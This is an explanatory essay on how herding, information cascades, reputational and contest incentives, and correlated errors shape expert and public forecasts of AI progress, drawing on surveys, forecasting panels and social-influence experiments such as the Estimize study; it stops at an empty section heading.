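# How group consensus and social influence shape expert and public forecasts of AI progress

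## How forecasts of AI progress are made, and where other people's opinions enter

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of when AI systems will be able to do something they cannot yet do, or of how well they will do it by a given date. The best-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. Forecasters usually spread probability over a range of years and call the result an AI timeline. Governments, investors and campaigners now use these timelines to decide what to prepare for and how soon.

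People who forecast AI progress read the same reports and quote each other's medians, and many of them work in a small number of organisations. So when a dozen forecasts agree, it matters whether they are a dozen separate opinions or one opinion repeated. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they take the agreement of these "independent methods" to strengthen the signal. Later they warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. If the errors are correlated, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though how much weaker is an open question.

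### Four kinds of forecast

The most familiar kind of forecast is the survey of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey focused on "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not it was adopted, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, for which being human matters in itself.

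Researchers who run surveys ask for forecasts in two ways. In the 2019 survey behind Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), some respondents answered "How likely is it that HLMI [high-level machine intelligence] exists in 10 years?", and then the same question for later dates. Others estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, and then higher percentages. Definitions have also changed. An earlier survey asked about a machine able to do most professions about as well as a typical human, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) raised that standard to all tasks and at lower cost. Comparing dates from the older and newer surveys therefore means comparing answers to different questions.

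Organisers of panels and tournaments choose their participants, and often pay and score them. The two that matter most here are the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), in which experts and practised forecasters argued with one another, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 and sends out a survey about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the US public. Superforecasters have top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions; most of those on the panel finished in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. For one question in the first LEAP survey, panelists forecast the highest score any AI model would reach by set dates on FrontierMath, a collection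 of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days.

Anybody can submit a forecast on an open platform. The largest for this subject is Metaculus, where more than 1,700 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question open since August 2020. To count, a single system must meet four conditions, including a test of general robotic skill and a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to expose the machine. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, also titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, resolves by the same criteria. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, XPT's superforecasters and a well-regarded forecasting group called Samotsvety also used this definition. The shared definition makes their answers comparable, but any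 flaw in its wording affects them all.

The last kind is the published model or scenario with named authors. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* forecasts AGI by predicting when enough computing power will be available to match an estimate of what the human brain uses. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes one possible course of events in detail. It is based on a forecast of when a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, will arrive. Unlike with a survey, readers can see the reasoning in these works and dispute a particular step. These works are also quoted far more than any single survey response, which gives a few authors unusual reach.

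### What can be scored, and what cannot

For a yes-or-no question the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a person gave and what happened, with 1 standing for "yes" and 0 for "no". Take a forecaster who gave 80%:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

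The Brier score penalizes a forecaster for copying a number she doesn't believe. If she believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Lower scores are better. Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only if she reports what she believes. If she thinks 30% but writes 60% because everyone else has, her expected score is 0.09 worse. The difficulty is deciding whether the others' 60% gives her good reason to change her belief, in which case reporting the new belief carries no such penalty. LEAP uses the Brier score for its probability questions and related rules for quantities and ranges.

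In practice, incentives are more complicated. Murphy and colleagues point out that large prizes for the top few forecasters can tempt people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe. Metaculus compares its members with one another as well as with chance, so they have some reason to care what the others forecast.

Nobody can yet usefully score forecasts of AGI, because AGI has not arrived and there are no settled cases to score. Partial checks are of limited help. For example, if one person gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gave it 1%, and the date passes without AGI, their Brier scores will be 0.01 and 0.0001. That difference is almost no evidence of which person understood the subject better, because it takes many questions to tell skill from luck and AGI is only one.

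Forecasts of AGI also depend on how it is defined. For its spring 2026 survey, LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus requires robotics, which LEAP leaves out, but 80,000 Hours notes that a system could meet the Metaculus conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. So when two groups give different dates for AGI, they may be defining it differently. Wording can change forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave even odds of machines beating humans at every task by 2047, but of all occupations being fully automatable only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

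Forecasts about benchmarks are much easier to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, such as FrontierMath. The evaluation group METR publishes a related measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times in five on tasks that take an expert about three hours. METR also reports a 50% horizon, which is longer for the same model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, opened on April 20, in which LEAP panelists forecast the longest 80% horizon of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a new result that was already double the starting value. Forecasts can also be checked a year at a time. Epoch AI's *How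 well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares one group's forecasts with what happened in 2025, and AI Futures Project invited a new set of forecasts in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

A benchmark score settles a forecast about that benchmark, but not necessarily the larger question of AI progress. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) stresses that a result depends not only on the model but also on the version of the test, how the tester prompts the model and the computing budget allowed. Test questions can also leak into the training data. Someone who is good at forecasting benchmark questions that resolve in December may be poor at forecasting vague ones that resolve in 2045. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for weighing the forecasting skill of superforecasters against the technical knowledge of AI researchers. Without scores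 for the question people care about most, forecasters understandably look at what others think.

### Where other people's opinions come in

Some of the influence comes from the page where forecasters enter their predictions. Metaculus displays the quartiles of the community's forecast next to a column headed "My Prediction". When the community median on one question was July 2032, a newcomer who guessed 2060 could immediately see how far they were from the median. The background text can also introduce other people's opinions. For a related question on "weakly general" AI, Metaculus (2023) cites a study in which half of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040.

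Other forecasting questions are about opinion itself. LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen. Answering requires a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. The design is reasonable, since somebody has to judge whether such a vaguely defined event has happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, go further and propose measuring how well forecasters predict one another's judgments when the outcome will not be known in time. The older Delphi technique explicitly lets panelists influence one another. As Rowe and Wright (2001) describe it in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, anonymous panelists exchange information over several rounds, and the average of the last round is the group's judgment.

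Forecasters also draw on what they have already read. LEAP collects written reasons along with the numbers, and these give a rare look at that influence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes forecasts of the chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and its partners were "close to solving" one of them. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who thought AI was nowhere near solving one. Many panelists started from published projections by Boston Consulting Group and Bloomberg when forecasting how much electricity AI would use. None of this proves that anybody copied. A remark from a company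 head may reflect inside knowledge or may be advertising, and the panelist has to guess which.

The influence of colleagues and employers is harder to see in the data. Among the experts who answered LEAP's first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which the risks of AI are a major concern, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found no meaningful change in the overall results, but this does not rule out influence across the whole field. Several panelists skip questions because they have inside information, so employers can also affect who answers. The same person can also contribute to more than one forecast. Eli Lifland is a leader of Samotsvety and a co-author of *AI 2027*, so the two are not fully independent sources.

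AI itself is a newer channel of influence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) treats chatbots as a new form of social influence, a single authoritative source that many forecasters consult in private. If a hundred people each ask the same model, they may feel that they reached their views independently. Reliance on AI has gone far enough that language models wrote most of the RAND review's text, with humans directing the work and checking the facts.

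### Copying, shared news and shared training

Suppose four people in an office all expect the city's new tram line to open two years late. One of them may have said so at lunch, and the other three adopted that estimate. Each may have read that morning that the builder was bankrupt. Or all four may have trained as civil engineers and learned the same rule of thumb about how far such projects overrun.

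When four people make similar forecasts about trams, an observer can't tell from the agreement alone why they agree. If they copied one another, the four forecasts reflect only one opinion. If they read the same news, they each responded sensibly to the same fact, and their agreement is as reliable as the newspaper. If they share a rule of thumb that happens to be wrong for trams, they will all err in the same direction even if none of them listened to the others.

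Herding means moving one's stated forecast toward those of others beyond what the information in their forecasts justifies. Only the lunch table example can be herding, and even there, the others would have good reason to move if the first speaker's sister runs the tram project. Deference means adopting another person's forecast out of trust, without checking the reasoning. It may be herding or good sense, depending on whether the trust is earned. The baseline for comparison is a person's independent impression, which is what they would believe from their own evidence and reasoning, leaving aside what others believe. Hardly anybody records one before looking at the community median, which is a large part of why it is hard to tell whether forecasters are herding.

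Forecasters of AI progress can reach similar views without influencing each other, because they share evidence and assumptions. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between two of the large researcher surveys, and the combined HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier from one survey to the next. By then everyone had seen both the product and other people's reactions to it, and the survey totals cannot separate the effects of the two. The measurements also come from few sources. In Costa's audit sample, 52 of 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. Two forecasters who have never heard of each other will both change their forecasts when METR publishes, and both will be misled if METR's tasks are unrepresentative. Much of the field also assumes that investment and computing power will keep growing roughly as they have, and people who extrapolate the same trend from the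 same data get similar dates.

These problems need different remedies. Hiding the community median would reduce copying, but it wouldn't correct a skewed benchmark, which requires a second group to measure independently. Sarma and colleagues want to counter shared assumptions by bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who were trained to extrapolate trends differently.

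This leaves three questions. How strongly do other people's forecasts influence AI forecasters? Does that influence explain their errors, particularly their repeated underestimates, or would they have made the same errors working alone? And how does it affect the debate about a pause, a deliberate halt or slowing of the development of more capable AI, in which people can cite what "the experts" expect to argue for acting now or for waiting?

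## Why forecasters who watch one another can go wrong together

In the early 1990s economists showed that a group can settle on a wrong answer even when every member reasons correctly and wants only to be right. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with a hundred people who arrive one after another and choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be the better one, 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A.

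The second person can work out that the first had a tip for A. Her own tip is for B, so the two cancel, and she also chooses A because of the 51% chance that it is better. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem. All hundred end up in A, although the tips together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known about it and chosen B, and so would everyone behind him. Banerjee calls the harm her choice does to the rest of the queue a "herd externality".

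### Information cascades

An information cascade occurs when each person sensibly ignores their own evidence and copies those before them, so later choices add no information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced the term in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). They reached the idea independently of Banerjee and calculated how often a cascade settles on the wrong answer. In their simplest case, the two possible answers are equally likely at the outset. People see the earlier choices but not the private evidence behind them, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

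Suppose forecasters take turns predicting, yes or no, whether an AI system will pass some test by the end of next year. Each person's private signal is right two times in three.

- The first person follows her signal.
- The second person can infer that signal. If his own agrees with it, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two cancel and he tosses a coin.
- The third person has heard "yes" twice, but her own signal is "no". Two yeses in a row have a probability of 5/9 if the truth is yes (2/3 × 5/6) and 2/9 if it is no (1/3 × 2/3), so they favour yes by 5 to 2. Her signal favours no by 2 to 1. Yes is still ahead, by 5 to 4, and she answers yes.

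The third person would have answered yes with either signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from her answer and also says yes regardless of signal, as does everyone after that. A cascade can therefore begin with the third person.

When each person's signal is right two times in three, the first two people start a correct cascade 5/9 of the time and a wrong one 2/9 of the time. The remaining 2/9 of the time their answers differ and cancel, and the third person starts afresh. In the long run, 2 sequences in 7 end in a wrong cascade, so watching others reduces the error rate only from 33% for a person working alone to 29%. If a hundred people had shown each other their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the thirty years of work that followed, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer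 and colleagues (2021) find that people who see only each other's choices get less than half of the improvement they would get from seeing the signals; in this example, they get a seventh.

A well-informed leader can make this worse. If the first person is known to be slightly more accurate than the others, the second defers to her at once, and so does everyone else. The group's choice then depends on her signal alone, and in the example its error rate goes back up to almost 1 in 3. The review mentions an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, where according to the Talmud judges voted in order from most junior to most senior.

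Cascades are also fragile. A cascade of a million people rests on no more evidence than a cascade of three, so people who understand this will abandon it in response to weak new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public announcement less informative than one person's private signal can make people consult their own evidence again. The group may then settle on the opposite answer.

These results need only some order in who speaks, not a strict queue, and a running tally of the answers works as well as the full history. A bigger difference between the example and AI forecasting is that most AI forecasters report probabilities or dates. If the second person in the example could report a probability, they would say 50% instead of tossing a coin, and the third could then work out both signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that cascades do not occur when people's choices vary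 smoothly with their private evidence. So a strict cascade should be rare on a platform like Metaculus, at least if readers can tell what each forecaster had seen before answering, which a community median does not show.

Cascades are more plausible when people express their views by choosing between a few options, such as whether to sign an open letter, join an AI company or describe themselves as having "short timelines". They can also arise on a continuous scale if near misses bring no reward. In Banerjee's formal model, people herd when choosing points on a line, only one of which brings a reward.

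### Reputation and prizes

The diners only want a good dinner, but a professional forecaster also wants to look like someone worth listening to. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who care about their reputation in the labour market may copy one another's investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides on the model, *Reputational Herding* (2011), sum up the motive as "share the blame". In the model, able managers see parts of the same truth, while poor ones see unrelated noise. Observers therefore suspect that a manager who loses alone is incompetent, but if two managers make the same losing investment, they suspect that something unforeseeable misled them both.

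Scharfstein and Stein believed that their result depended on this correlation between what able managers see. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally does not. Suppose everybody starts out 60% confident that an investment is good. It gains 1 if good and loses 2 if bad, and private signals are right two times in three. The first manager gets a favourable signal, which raises her confidence to 75%, and she invests. The second gets an unfavourable signal, which cancels the first and leaves him at 60%. The owner of the money would want him to decline, because the expected return is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. But if observers judge him only by whether his choice matched the outcome, he invests, because investing gives him a 60% chance of looking right and declining gives him 40%.

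A forecaster who gives a date can shade it instead of copying outright. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, analyse this case. Say the consensus date for some milestone is 2040, a forecaster's own evidence taken alone points to 2030, and she considers the two equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 2035. In general it is

(*τs* + *νμ*) / (*τ* + *ν*),

where *μ* is the consensus, *s* is her own evidence, and *ν* and *τ* are their precisions (one divided by the variance). An employer who believes she is honest will work backwards from 2035 and conclude that her private evidence said 2030. She herself expects the truth to be near 2035, so she expects her evidence to look five years off. If she reports 2037.5, the employer will infer that her evidence pointed to 2035, which makes her look better informed than she is.

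Employers who understand this will stop taking the numbers at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honest reporting then cannot be sustained. In the outcome they describe, the forecaster can credibly convey whether her evidence falls above or below the consensus, but not by how much.

Prizes have the opposite effect. In a contest where the forecast closest to the truth wins and people who tie share the prize, there will be many winners if the truth is near the consensus. A forecaster therefore does better by moving away from the consensus, giving up a little accuracy for a much larger share if she wins. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen derive, the weight on her own evidence is (√(*τ*² + 4*ντ*) − *τ*) / 2*ν*. With equal precisions this is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for an honest forecaster. So the same person with the same evidence might report 2037.5 to a trusting employer,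 2035 in private and 2033.8 in a contest.

Most forecasters have some incentive both to agree with others and to stand out. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combined these incentives in one model and found that they cancel out only by coincidence. They then fitted the model to the growth forecasts that economists gave *Business Week* for 1972 to 2004. The economists put a weight of about 0.27 on their private information, twice the optimal 0.13, so they were exaggerating their differences. This is some evidence against the assumption that professionals always herd, although economists who believed in different models could produce a similar pattern. Other studies that Marinovic and colleagues review did find herding among financial analysts, especially among the less experienced and in forecasts further ahead.

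AI forecasters probably vary a lot in which incentive they face. The contest model fits a tournament with large prizes for the top few and, to some extent, a public leaderboard. The reputational model fits a junior analyst or academic whose name is on the forecast. It may fit forecasts of AGI dates especially well, because the predicted date may not arrive until long after the forecaster's employer has decided whom to promote. In Marinovic and colleagues' model, forecasters who care only about reputation, and whose forecasts nobody can check, always repeat the consensus.

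Well-known forecasters may behave differently, because a forecaster who knows she is good has a reason to show it with a bold number. One study in the same review found that older and more established economists made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. Heads of AI companies have another incentive, since predicting an early date can help to attract investment. The closest parallel in finance is stock analysts, among whom the more optimistic have had better careers even after allowing for accuracy. All of this evidence comes from economics and finance, so applying it to AI is guesswork, though I expect the long wait to learn whether a forecast was right to matter more for AGI than for next year's growth rate.

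### Why a hundred forecasters may be worth five

Averaging forecasts works because guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late. Errors that forecasters share stay in the average, whatever the reason they share them.

Suppose *N* forecasters each have an error with variance *σ*², and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*. The variance of the error in their average is

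*σ*² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*.

If *n* forecasters were fully independent, the variance would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

For 100 forecasters and a correlation *ρ* of 0.2, the effective number of independent forecasters, *n*, is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. Adding another 900 people barely raises *n*, because it cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 5.

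| Forecasters | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.05 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, treat the general case, where sources may differ in quality and in how they depend on one another. They similarly conclude that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly.

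The *ρ* in the formula is the correlation between forecasters' errors. Forecasters who agree because they are all nearly right have highly correlated forecasts, but their errors may be uncorrelated. Nobody can distinguish this from agreement due to shared errors without knowing the outcomes, so nobody knows what *ρ* is for AGI forecasts.

The spread of the forecasts won't reveal the problem either, and can make it look smaller. Suppose 100 forecasters have individual errors with a standard deviation of ten years, again with *ρ* = 0.2. Someone who estimated the standard error of the average from the spread alone, assuming independence, would get about 0.9 years. The true figure is about 4.6 years, because the shared error shifts all the forecasts together and leaves their spread unchanged.

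People make the same mistake when they count one source several times. Suppose a new evaluation's result is twice as likely if AI will reach some milestone by 2028 as if it won't. A reader who gave the milestone a 50% chance should now give it 67%. She then hears from two commentators who also lean towards yes, and treats each as separate evidence of the same strength. Her odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. If both commentators were only reacting to the evaluation, her estimate should still be 67%.

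If she does this regularly, events that she puts at 89% will happen two times in three. Her average Brier score on them will be 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% to everything, because her overconfidence outweighs the benefit of her information.

Averaging forecasts can mislead even if everybody is honest and nobody copies. If a hundred forecasters, like the one described earlier, each split the difference between a consensus of 2040 and their own independent evidence, which centres on 2030, their average forecast will be about 2035. But anyone who could pool their evidence would say 2030, because a hundred independent pieces of evidence should almost completely outweigh one old consensus. The average counts that consensus a hundred times. Marinovic and colleagues describe this bias, and add that if forecasters rely heavily enough on public information, recruiting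 more of them can make the average less informative. A published median could therefore lag behind the evidence even if no forecaster has done anything wrong.

### Saying what the group finds respectable

Besides wanting to be accurate or to seem accurate, people want to stay on good terms with those around them, and they shade what they say to do so. Psychologists call this normative conformity. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. Kuran was mainly interested in politics, but people can misstate their beliefs for the same reason. A professor who privately expects AGI within five years might say "decades, if ever" in a department where anything sooner sounds like science fiction. An engineer at an AI company who privately expects it to take decades might not tell colleagues.

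This differs from reputational herding because the outcome hardly matters to the professor, who is worried about how his forecast sounds now rather than how it will look in 2040. It also differs from a cascade, in which people act on what they really believe after watching others. If his colleagues stopped disapproving, he would give a different answer at once, with no new evidence about AI.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also contrast cascades, which break easily, with conformity that rests on sanctions or on a dislike of standing out, which usually survives small shocks. Sometimes a small shock does break this second kind of conformity, and a simple example shows why that is hard to foresee. Ten researchers all privately think the respectable view of AI progress is too slow. One will say so regardless, another will once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who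 needs to hear nine. All ten end up speaking out. If the researcher who needed one colleague is replaced by someone who needs two, only the first speaks, and the department still looks almost unanimous even though the ten private opinions are the same as before.

If enough people do this, most members of a group can be wrong about what most members think, a state called pluralistic ignorance.

### What one would see in the data

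Marinovic and colleagues point out that honest forecasters with poor information can produce a tight cluster of forecasts that badly misses the truth, a pattern commentators often treat as herding. If each person's private evidence is only a tenth as precise as the public consensus, each should move only an eleventh of the way from the consensus towards that evidence, so they will all miss together when the consensus is wrong.

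A better test is to check whether forecasts on one side of the consensus tend to be too high or too low. If people who forecast a higher benchmark score than the consensus are honest and use their evidence well, the result should be above their forecasts about as often as below. If they are shading their forecasts towards the consensus, the result should be above them more often, because they didn't move far enough from the consensus. If they are exaggerating to win a contest, the result should be below their forecasts more often. Financial economists have run such tests on analysts' earnings forecasts, and Ottaviani and Sørensen interpret the results as clear evidence of exaggeration.

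For AI forecasts, the test needs questions from many periods. A surprise jump in capability makes almost everyone's forecasts too low on every benchmark at once, so fifty questions from a single year may provide little more evidence than one question.

The other explanations imply different patterns in the forecasts. In a cascade, the early forecasts should contain nearly all the information, so later ones should add almost nothing to the group's accuracy. Separate groups with the same evidence should sometimes settle on opposite answers, depending on who spoke first. Minor news should also be able to reverse a cascade. A large shift after major news, like the one in the researcher surveys after ChatGPT, could reflect either a broken cascade or sensible updating. Forecasters who share evidence but don't copy one another should change their forecasts at the same time even when they can't see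 each other's answers. An experimenter can test this by hiding the answers.

Reputational herding and preference falsification should both shrink when people answer anonymously. Comparing the same people's named and anonymous forecasts would check for them fairly directly, but not perfectly, because economists often seem to send anonymous surveys the numbers they have already prepared for publication. When Marinovic and colleagues compared an anonymous survey with a named one, the anonymous forecasts were more spread out, which could mean less herding or more exaggeration. Questions that will resolve soon could help separate reputational herding from preference falsification, because the prospect of being checked should restrain someone who wants to look accurate but have little effect on someone who wants to sound respectable.

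### When it is right to defer

Forecasters should still pay attention to each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that humans and other animals learn from others because others often know something useful. Even in the cascade example, the third person was right to copy, because "yes" was correct 5 times in 9 when her own signal was "no".

The case for deferring to others is stronger when some people know more. Suppose a specialist is right nine times in ten on a kind of question and a newcomer is right two times in three. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 1 for the specialist's answer against 2 to 1 for the newcomer's, so the specialist is right about 82% of the time. The newcomer will therefore be wrong less often if she adopts the specialist's answer than if she keeps her own. It would take four newcomers with independent evidence, all disagreeing with the specialist, to make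 the specialist's answer the less likely one.

A cascade harms the people who choose later, because they can't learn what the copier knew. Banerjee notes that there is no loss with only two people in the model, because nobody comes after the second. This suggests that forecasters could keep most of the benefit of deference by reporting two numbers: an independent impression for others to learn from, and a final forecast for making decisions that takes everyone else into account. Publishing their reasons would also help, because people in the model who can see each other's evidence as well as each other's choices eventually get the right answer almost every time.

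People still have to know whom to defer to. In the example, everyone knew that the specialist was right nine times in ten. A forecaster can build up a record like that by predicting next year's benchmarks, but no such record exists for AGI, so people have to judge forecasters by their credentials, the quality of their arguments, or how many others already trust them. Going by how many others trust a forecaster is risky, because those others may have decided the same way.

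## Experiments and tournaments in which forecasters see each other's answers

An experimenter who controls what each person sees can tell copying from shared evidence far more easily than someone who has only the finished forecasts. The best-known experiments of this kind are Solomon Asch's conformity studies of the 1950s. Asch asked groups of male college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for him, and they agreed on a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds, the real subjects gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time, although people who judged the lines alone were almost never wrong. Roughly a quarter of the subjects never conformed. When subjects wrote their answers privately, they conformed much less, so many of those who conformed aloud probably knew the right answer and did not want to stand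 out.

Forecasters don't know the right answer, and other people may know something they don't, so it can be sensible to move their estimates towards other people's. The experiments closest to forecasting therefore ask people to estimate a quantity they don't know, show them what others said, and let them answer again.

### Converging with and without becoming more accurate

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich about geography and crime statistics, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between attempts they saw the average answer of their group of 12, all the individual answers, or, as a control, nothing. When students could see other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's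 collective estimate did not improve. The students grew more confident, yet the true value ended up nearer the edge of their range of estimates, so their agreement would have misled an outsider who took it as a sign of precision.

This surprised people who had studied the Delphi technique. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) points out that Rowe, Wright and McColl had found the opposite in 2005. In their study, panelists who received statistics or arguments from the previous round became more accurate than those who received nothing.

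Becker, Brackbill and Centola's *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) also found that influence could improve a group's accuracy. The experiment put 1,360 people into groups of 40 and varied whose estimates each person could see. In some groups, each person saw the average estimate of a few others, and everyone had equal influence. Their estimates became more alike, as they had in Zurich, but the group average also became more accurate. In other groups, everyone saw the estimate of the same central person. Those groups drifted towards that person's opinion, which often made their average less accurate.

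The groups without a dominant member improved because people whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less. Suppose two people guess a quantity whose true value is 100. One says 110 and the other 200, so their average is 155. If each moves a third of the way towards the other, they will say 140 and 170, which are closer together but still average 155. That is roughly what happened in Zurich. If instead the better guesser moves only a tenth of the way and the worse one moves half, they will say 119 and 155, and the average falls to 137.

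Influence therefore helps if stubborn people tend to be the well-informed ones. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using such differences between people. It also describes how influence can do harm when most of a group starts out wrong in the same direction. People then move towards the more common answers and cluster more tightly around the error.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 subjects in all. They found that a dominant member's effect on the group's accuracy depends on how the initial estimates are distributed, and argue that this explains much of the conflict between earlier studies. For example, if nine people guess close to the true value of 100 and a tenth guesses 2,000, the average is about 290. If everyone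 then listens to one member picked at random, the group will move towards the truth nine times in ten. But if the ten guesses are scattered evenly around 100, the average is already right, and listening to any one person will probably make it less accurate.

Forecasts of AGI dates look more like the lopsided case, since a few people always name a year centuries away. But surveys and platforms mostly report medians, which such outliers barely affect. If everyone follows a famous forecaster, this therefore helps the group less than the example suggests, and it can still pull the whole group towards that forecaster's mistakes.

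### Hiding the consensus on Estimize

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) reports an experiment on Estimize, a website where financial analysts, students and other members of the public forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Users normally saw the site's current consensus and everyone's individual forecasts on a company's page. During the second and third quarters of 2015, Da and Huang hid these from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. The "blind" users could still see Wall Street's consensus. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by another user who could see everything. This gave them 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 pairs each.

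The users who could see others' forecasts were individually more accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share, and their forecasts were about 11% less spread out. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth than the average of theirs for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, which seems too low. If the two averages were equally good, the blind average would still be closer for 62 or more of the 103 announcements about one time in 40.

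The pilot, which covered 13 stocks, restored the page for blind users once they had submitted their forecasts and let them revise immediately. The average of their blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of their revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Revising usually improved the individual forecasts but made their average less accurate.

But the differences were small. For Apple, with 133 forecasters, the blind average missed by 7.44 cents and the revised one by 7.45. The blind average did worst on the drug company Gilead, where it missed by nearly three cents more than the revised one. Across all 13 stocks, the misses added up to $2.98 for both averages. So hiding the consensus helped slightly more often than not, but it did not reduce the total error in the pilot.

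Because of the experiment's results, Estimize has hidden other people's forecasts from users until they enter their own since November 2015. Its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time in the year after the switch. That is encouraging, although other things about the site may have changed over the same period.

Da and Huang call what they found herding, but they estimate that users on the whole still gave their private information more weight than was ideal for their own accuracy. Seeing the consensus improved users' own forecasts but made the average less accurate, because users who leaned on the consensus added less of their private information to the average. This is the same kind of harm as in Banerjee's restaurant queue, but milder, because nobody ignored their own information completely.

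Some users also had far more influence than others. Da and Huang ranked users by how often others viewed their forecasts, using a version of the method Google used to rank web pages. The most viewed users were no more accurate than the rest, but the final consensus tended to move in the direction of their forecasts, whether those were above or below the consensus. This resembles the groups with a central member in Becker, Brackbill and Centola's experiment, although nobody had assigned these users to the centre.

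### Four months of argument about AI risk

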